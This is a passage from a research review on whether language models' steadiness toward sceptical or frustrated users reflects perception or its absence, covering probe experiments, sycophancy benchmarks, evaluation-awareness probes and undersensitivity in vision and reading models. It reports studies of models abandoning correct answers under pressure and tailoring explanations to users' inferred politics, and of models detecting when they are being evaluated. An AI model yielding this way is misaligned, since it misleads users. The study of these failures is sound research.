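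A negative result also applies only to the intervention tried. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe their failure to steer a robot as a narrow result because they used one direction, one layer and one strength. In the scepticism case, an unchanged climate answer means little unless the shift at least changes the report.

### Predictions for Mistral

Cheon did not run these six tests on Mistral, so the outcomes below are predictions based on other experiments with Mistral-7B models.

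1. *Equivalence.* A margin of 0.012 would be a tenth of the change in Llama. Since Mistral's measured change is 0.002, it would pass if the standard error is below about 0.006, and it probably would. But Mistral's scores for consensus assertion are close to the bottom of the scale, so this measure could hardly show a retreat from the consensus. Judges should also compare pairs of answers. If the margin is 45–55% of pairs judged firmer, the study needs about 860 pairs for an 80% chance of passing when there is no real difference. The outcome of that comparison is harder to predict.

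2. *Question about the user.* Mistral will probably report strong scepticism correctly, because the remark is in plain language and Chen and colleagues found that Mistral encodes and uses opinions stated by users. Chance-level reports would support Cheon's account, especially if the probabilities of the options also failed to distinguish sceptical from neutral users.

3. *Stronger remarks.* Mistral's reports should become more accurate between mild and strong scepticism, while its climate answers stay within the margin. If the answers start to move only where the reports start to succeed, that would be evidence for accidental robustness.

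4. *A task where the attitude matters.* Mistral will probably recommend the leaflet about common doubts more often to sceptics than to worried users. This is the least certain prediction, and the most important one for deciding whether Mistral sets the doubt aside or is disconnected.

5. *Patching.* Copying the states at the remark should change the report. Copying only the later states should have a weaker effect in Mistral than in Llama. If Cheon's probes read a late token, this would explain the score of 72%, because Mistral would leave most of the doubt at the words that express it.

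6. *Stronger internal signal.* Mistral's climate answer will probably move. Mistral gives way to some users who state a wrong answer, and Cheon found that it also starts to react after several turns of scepticism.

If these predictions are right, Cheon is wrong that Mistral fails to perceive the doubt but right that its steadiness partly depends on how weakly the doubt registers. If instead the reports stay at chance until the user denies the science outright, and the climate answer changes from that point on, those results would support Cheon's explanation much more strongly than the probes do.

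### What should count as understanding?

Correctly labelling a user as sceptical is too low a standard, because a model can identify an influence and still be swayed by it. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B 50 images of coloured polygons with marks that suggested a wrong answer. When they added a text hint for the same answer, the model mentioned at least one cue in 43 explanations, up from 7, but it also chose the wrong answer 49 times, up from 44.

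Steadiness alone is also too low a standard, since even a printed encyclopaedia meets it. A better standard is selectivity, by which a model understands a user's scepticism, in the sense that matters here, if it responds to the scepticism where it is relevant and stays steady where it is not. This standard distinguishes setting the doubt aside from the other three explanations.

The standard should cover both pressure and evidence. A model has no new reason to change its answer when a user repeats a doubt five times, but it does when the user provides a reliable measurement that contradicts that answer. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) turn this distinction into two rules for conversations with simulated users: resist pressure, and update with evidence. A model breaks one of these rules if it always yields or if it never changes its position.

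In the tests of eight models, the models changed position under pressure without supporting evidence in 33% of the conversations designed to test sycophancy (14–46% across models). They always updated when given evidence, but many of these updates may have been easy for a sycophantic model. In the example that illustrates the rule, the new evidence supports what the user already suspects, so a model that agrees with everything would pass. Evidence that goes against the user's wishes is a harder test, because pressure and evidence then favour opposite answers.

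Pulipaka and colleagues also score whether a model responds properly to the user's feelings and choices. Instructing Gemini 3.8 Flash to prioritise accuracy reduced its sycophancy failures from 64.4% to 7.4%, but raised its failures on this second measure from 5.5% to 41.8%. A prompt written to balance the two reduced sycophancy failures to 24.9% without raising the other failures above 5.5%. The same model can therefore respond to a user's feelings or ignore them depending on its instructions, so a cold reply doesn't show that it failed to notice them.

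One could object that selectivity may come from separate mechanisms. One part of a model might adjust its tone to every user, while another retrieves facts without access to the user's attitude. Such a model would pass the leaflet test and give steady climate answers without judging whether that attitude is relevant.

A question whose factual answer depends on the user's view would help expose this. For example, a user could ask which part of their remark a climate scientist would dispute. The model must use the user's doubt to select the facts for this answer, although it should still ignore that doubt when explaining what warmed the planet. No finite set of tests can rule out a collection of narrow habits, but that explanation becomes less plausible as the model succeeds with more combinations of attitude and task.

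### When the internals are closed

Researchers can still run the first four tests on models available only through an interface. If the interface does not show token probabilities, they can estimate the probabilities by sampling the report many times. The argument about the added question also holds, as long as the model is decoder-only and the provider doesn't alter the text before that question.

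A model that writes a long private chain of thought can reread the remark and work out the user's attitude before reporting it. A correct report then shows that the model can recover the attitude by reasoning at length, but it may not have done so when answering the climate question. Turning reasoning off for both tasks, or keeping it very short, makes them easier to compare.

Researchers cannot patch a closed model or strengthen its internal signal, but they can write the user's attitude into the prompt. If the climate answer then changes, it probably stayed the same earlier because the doubt was implicit. The researchers should write this description themselves, because the model's own description may be wrong. When Ding and colleagues put InternVL3.5-8B's own boxes into the prompt for edited images, its answers followed the boxes in 62.3% of pairs, up from 24.6%. Its accuracy did not improve,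 because the boxes rarely gave the right count.

If a closed model reports the attitude correctly and adjusts its behaviour only where the attitude matters, this is good evidence that it detects the doubt elsewhere but does not act on it. A report that stays at chance is harder to interpret, because a researcher without access to the hidden states cannot tell whether the model lacks a usable code or encodes something that it does not identify as the attitude.

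An explanation that doesn't mention a cue is even less informative than one that reports it wrongly. When both misleading cues were present, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the wrong answer the cues pointed to 49 times, and 35 of its explanations mentioned only the text hint. Rahimiakbar and colleagues had not asked the model to identify the marks in the image, so they could not tell whether it had missed the marks or just not mentioned them.

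## Does robustness that comes from not noticing last?

The reason a model stays robust matters more if some kinds of robustness last longer than others. Cheon argues that accidental robustness disappears when a conversation gets longer or changes topic, whereas active robustness should generalise. By the same reasoning, accidental robustness could end when a developer improves the model's perception. Cheon's other results fit this argument only partly.

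### Five turns of scepticism

Cheon extended the climate questions into five-turn conversations in which the user grew more sceptical and ended with openly conspiratorial claims. The table shows how much each model's assertion of the consensus changed from the first turn to the fifth.

| Model | Cheon's label | Change in assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Accidental | +0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Active | −0.22 |
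| Llama-3.1-8B, all questions | Active | −0.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts only | Active | −0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, myths only | Active | +0.50 |

Llama's overall score fell from 2.63 to 2.54, which suggests that these figures are on the judge's 0-to-3 scale. They therefore can't be compared with the single-turn changes, which came from counting words and phrases.

Mistral fits the prediction because it stopped being unresponsive, but it asserted the consensus more firmly rather than giving way to the user. Qwen, whose robustness Cheon expects to generalise, had the largest overall drop in firmness. Llama's average change was small because it corrected myths much more firmly but stated facts much less firmly. On some questions it went from the strongest assertion to the weakest.

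All three models changed, so change alone does not distinguish accidental from active robustness. Cheon used a modest number of questions per condition and does not present the figures as precise estimates, so even the order of the models could be due to chance.

Cheon suggests that Mistral has a threshold, which sustained scepticism eventually exceeds. This is plausible, but Mistral might also have detected the scepticism in the first remark and responded to it only when the user expressed it again. Or it might have responded to the new claims, since a conspiracy theory contains more to rebut, regardless of what the model has inferred about the user. Asking Mistral about the user's attitude after each turn, which Cheon did not do, would help show whether the threshold lies in perception.

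### Other scientific topics

Llama's reaction to scepticism almost disappears outside climate science. Cheon combined the word counts into one score by adding hedging and false balance and subtracting consensus assertion. On climate questions, Llama's score fell by 0.046 for each step up in scepticism. The slope was 0.038 higher on evolution, at −0.008, and 0.051 higher on vaccines, at +0.005.

The near-zero slope for vaccines combines opposite changes on facts and myths. The effect on Llama's consensus assertion was +0.112 for climate facts but only +0.049 for vaccine facts, and it reversed from +0.133 for climate myths to −0.050 for vaccine myths. Qwen was more consistent, with increases of 0.065 on climate facts and 0.061 on vaccine facts.

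Cheon also writes that a change of topic can make Mistral react. However, Cheon describes Mistral's climate effect, which was only 0.002, as collapsing on vaccines. The main evidence that Mistral's steadiness breaks therefore comes from the five-turn conversations, which were about climate.

From these results, Cheon builds a taxonomy with four classes.

| Class | Example | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
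| Active, consistent across domains | Qwen | Represents the scepticism and responds similarly on each topic |
| Active, attenuated | Llama on vaccine facts | Responds in the same direction as on climate, but less |
| Active, reversed | Llama on vaccine myths | Rebuts myths less firmly when the user is sceptical |
| Accidental | Mistral | Does not represent the scepticism, and reacts under longer pressure or on another topic |

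The taxonomy is meant to classify robustness by whether it is active and whether it is stable across domains. But it has no class for a model that never noticed scepticism and stayed steady on every topic, so accidental robustness is unstable by definition. The "active, reversed" class is also an odd kind of robustness, because Llama's weaker rebuttals are a small step towards the sycophancy that Cheon set out to find.

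Mistral is the only accidental case, and its label depends on an ambiguous probe. Even if the label is right, one case can show only that accidental robustness sometimes ends. To show that it ends sooner than active robustness, a study would need to classify several models of each kind with a test of perception before measuring how long their robustness lasts. Among Cheon's three models, active robustness held up no better over five turns.

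### What happens when perception improves

The argument for fragility is stronger for voice models, where Luo and colleagues tested perception directly. Suppose a model notices a frustrated voice in a share p of recordings, noticing it changes accuracy by an average of e percentage points, and an unnoticed voice has no effect. Then

change in accuracy = p × e

Suppose that noticing the frustration lowers the model's accuracy by 20 points. If the model notices it only 2% of the time, average accuracy falls by 0.4 points, which is far too little for the study to detect. If the next version notices it 60% of the time and is otherwise the same, average accuracy falls by 12 points.

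The formula also shows how much an invariance test can reveal. If accuracy changes by no more than 5 points, e can be no larger than 5/p. That limit is 7.7 points for a signal the model notices 65% of the time, but 250 points, which rules out nothing, for one it notices 2% of the time. We therefore learn something about how the models respond to frustration from their steady accuracy under frustrated wording, but almost nothing from their steady accuracy under a frustrated voice. The formula is only a rough model, since MiMo-V2.6-Flash became more accurate with a frustrated voice that it almost never reported.

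Luo and colleagues expect that training models to attend to tone will make them register weaker emotion. Some models that are robust because they don't perceive emotion may then start to change their behaviour in response to it, beginning with recordings in which the words and the voice both express frustration. They therefore recommend repeating the tests on each new version.

Drift is not inevitable, because e might be close to zero. All eight models perceived the frustrated wording with no detectable loss of accuracy, and the same might be true of a frustrated voice once they perceive the frustration in it. But other experiments give some reason for concern. *RoleBreak* (2026), a test of spoken role-play, used the same user utterances in neutral, happy, angry and sad voices. Safety scores differed by up to 4.5 points between voices, and persona scores by up to 5.6. Part of these differences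 may be noise, because the highest and lowest of four scores would differ even if emotion had no effect.

Training text models for empathy can also make them less reliable. According to *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), such training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 points when the user stated a belief. The 3.4-point difference suggests that users' beliefs had more influence on the models' answers after training. But most of the increase occurred even without a stated belief, so better perception of the user cannot explain it all.

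### Has anyone followed this across versions?

A direct test would measure perception and behaviour in successive versions of one model. No published study seems to have done this for scepticism or frustrated speech. The closest is *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), which examined 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. The checkpoints ranged from base models, trained only to predict text, through versions trained further on example answers and human preferences, to the released models.

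Base models rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every checkpoint with further training did. The base models' robustness could have been accidental, if they did not recognise an objection as a reason to respond differently. But they already deferred to claims in the prompt, and they ranked the sources of those claims in the same order as the later checkpoints did. They may therefore have recognised objections too, and learned to yield to them only in later training.

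The signal does not always become easier to decode in larger models, either. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that the accuracy of linear probes for whether a model is being tested rose with model size, following a power law. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, compared more sizes within each family and did not find this pattern. In Qwen 2.5, the probe's best AUROC rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion, and was 0.730 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion.

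Manek also asked the models directly whether each of 400 prompts came from an evaluation or from deployment. The smallest Gemma was right 77% of the time and the largest 51%. These results compare model sizes rather than versions, and the larger models may have encoded the distinction in a way that suited the probe less well. But a developer who scales up a model cannot assume that the larger one will detect everything the smaller one missed.

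### Steadiness by design

Some insensitivity is dependable because the system is designed to keep the signal from the model. As Luo and colleagues note, cascaded voice assistants first convert speech to text and pass only the transcript to the language model. Two recordings with the same transcript give the model the same input, so its answers cannot depend on the tone of voice, however capable it becomes. Examiners likewise mark scripts without names, because it is easier to withhold a name than to be sure that a marker will ignore it.

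The protection covers only what the transcript leaves out. A frustrated user may choose different words, or speak so fast that the transcript contains more errors, and the language model can react to both. Deleting a signal from the hidden states is less dependable than keeping it out of the input. For example, Belrose and colleagues' method guarantees only that no linear classifier can find the signal, so a later nonlinear layer might still recover it.

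Whether insensitivity lasts depends on whether its cause does, so even accidental insensitivity can be durable if its cause is hard to remove. In MiMo-Audio, for example, a better language model would still receive codes that have lost much of the signal from the voice.

### Perceiving a signal can move a model

A model that perceives a signal can respond to it badly, a weakness of active robustness that deliberate insensitivity avoids. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 people. They had two models explain political topics with and without a participant's conversations in the prompt. Participants rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation matched their political views. They also rated how accurately the model had inferred those views.

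Adding the conversations had no significant effect by itself. But explanations written with the conversations matched a participant's views more closely when the model had inferred those views more accurately. The match rose by 0.20 points per step of accuracy for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 0.12 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The models seem to have shifted their explanations towards the views of users whose politics they could identify.

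Participants who rate everything generously could also explain this result. They would give high scores both to the model's description of their views and to the explanations written with their conversations. Because the regression lets accuracy of inference affect only the ratings of those explanations, these scores would raise the coefficient even if the model had adapted nothing. It would help to rule this out if the analysis checked whether the same participants also gave higher ratings to explanations written without their conversations.

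Jain and colleagues also measured how often models failed to suggest that a user had done anything wrong in stories where other people had judged the user to be at fault. How well the model understood the user's personality made no significant difference to this rate. Llama 4 Scout excused users 15 percentage points more often after long conversations that contained no information about them. GPT-5.1 showed no significant increase even with a profile of the user. Learning about the user is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to become more agreeable.

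### Separating ignorance from yielding

A model that changes its answer after an objection may have abandoned something it knew or replaced one guess with another. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, separate these cases by recording whether the first answer was correct and whether the model kept it under pressure. They tested three models on multiple-choice questions in six languages. They used four kinds of pressure, such as telling the model that it was wrong or that most people disagreed, but never suggested a particular answer. The table shows the results for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

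| Model | Robust (right, kept) | True sycophancy (right, changed) | Honest uncertainty (wrong, kept) | Uninformed deference (wrong, changed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% | 23.4% | 11.0% | 41.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40.8% | 22.9% | 9.5% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 60.5% | 16.5% | 8.3% | 14.7% |

Llama changed its answer in 64.6% of trials and Qwen in 49.8%. Almost all of this gap comes from questions the models had initially got wrong. But Llama also started with fewer correct answers, and it changed 49% of them, compared with 36% for Qwen. A fair comparison therefore needs the rate of change among correct answers as well as across all trials.

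In 40–45% of the cases of uninformed deference, the model switched from a wrong answer to the correct one. On a question with four options, a random switch away from a wrong answer would be right only a third of the time, although Pokharel and Agrawal compare the result to a coin flip. The objection may have led the models to reconsider with some success.

Higher accuracy did not always make a model steadier. Qwen answered 70% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly in English and 60% in Japanese, but under pressure it gave up 64% of its correct answers in English and only 10% in Japanese. One explanation is that Qwen detects objections less well in Japanese, which would make its steadiness there accidental. The matrix cannot test this because it measures whether the model can answer correctly, not whether it detects the pressure, so its "robust" cell can contain both active and accidental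 robustness.

Another result counts somewhat against that explanation. When Pokharel and Agrawal told Qwen to translate the question into English and reason in English before answering, the rate at which it gave up correct answers fell by 27 percentage points, averaged over the languages. If Qwen yielded because English made the objections easier to notice, this instruction should have raised the rate in the other languages. But step-by-step reasoning without the translation reduced yielding by almost as much, so the reasoning could have masked such an effect. A more direct test would be to ask Qwen in each language whether the user agrees with its answer.

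### When the signal should change the answer

Computer vision researchers studied harmful insensitivity before language models became common assistants. Most work on adversarial examples had focused on tiny changes to an image that alter a network's classification but not the object a person sees. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) instead looked for changes that alter the object a person sees but not the network's output.

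They built an image classifier whose computation can run backwards, so that its final state determines the input exactly. One part of that state, z_s, contains the scores for the classes, and the classifier ignores the rest, z_n. They took z_s from one image and z_n from another, and ran the network F in reverse:

x = F⁻¹(z_s from the first image, z_n from the second)

The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as it gave the first image. Because the network is invertible, it kept all the information about the picture, but the classifier did not use the part that determined what a person would see. Jacobsen and colleagues found similar failures in an ordinary, non-invertible network.

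They attribute the problem partly to the usual training objective, which rewards a network for predicting the right label but not for using everything relevant to it. If a few features are enough to label the training images, training does not push the network to use the others. Training a classifier to be more robust can make this worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) showed that classifiers trained to resist small changes were more likely than undefended ones to miss changes in what the image showed. Training a language model to ignore users' doubts could cause a similar problem if the model also learned to ignore their evidence.

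*Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) reports the same fault in BERT. One passage described how the Spanish captured Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. Asked what Fort Caroline was renamed, BERT answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability. When "Robert Oppenheimer" replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question, BERT gave the same answer with 99% probability, although its training data included unanswerable questions.

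Welbl and colleagues replaced words or names in questions, searching for versions that made the model more confident in its original answer. Replacing words with others of the same part of speech succeeded on over 60% of questions after a short search and on up to 95% after a longer one. These rates overstate the problem, because only about half of the successful word replacements they inspected gave a well-formed question that called for a different response, compared with 84% of the name replacements.

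Training on such altered questions made the model less vulnerable, including to replacements it had not seen, without lowering its ordinary test scores. It also raised the score by up to 10.9 points when the training data contained misleading shortcuts that were absent from the test data. This supports part of Cheon's argument, since a model that learned to detect relevant changes performed better on unfamiliar data. It does not show that a model has to detect irrelevant signals, such as a user's tone, to remain robust.

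More recent models that take both images and text have a related weakness. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of an image that a question asked about and measured how much the probabilities P for the next token changed:

sensitivity = Σ P(token | clear image) × log [P(token | clear image) / P(token | blurred image)]

The result is zero if the probabilities stay the same. Zhang called a model insensitive on an example if the result was below 0.05. With natural logarithms, the result is 0.037 if the probability of "yes" falls from 90% to 80%, so a model counted as insensitive may still react slightly. Across six models and three benchmarks, 40–97% of examples fell below the threshold. When Zhang blurred the whole image in a check on one model, only 6% fell below it.

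Zhang then took 83 examples on which one of the models had been insensitive. Linear probes on the models' image encoders distinguished blurred from clear images with 72–79% accuracy, but the models' most likely answer changed on only 2–11% of the examples. Zhang concludes that the encoders register the change and the language models fail to use it.

The two figures are not directly comparable, because a probe at chance would score 50%, while unaffected answers would change 0% of the time. A probe can also detect blur without identifying the blurred object. Some answers should stay the same, since a blurred dog may still look like a dog. The insensitivity therefore includes some sensible answers as well as failures to use the image.

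The clearest failures are confident wrong answers that barely change when the image is blurred. On HallusionBench, a benchmark of misleading images and charts, these typically made up 25–30% of the fifth of examples least sensitive to blurring. But on another benchmark, Qwen3-VL was wrong less often where it was least sensitive (15%) than where it was most sensitive (25%), so low sensitivity does not reliably indicate a mistake.

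Qwen2.5-VL showed this insensitivity at least as often with 32 billion parameters as with 7 billion, although the larger version had the smallest share of confident errors among the six models.
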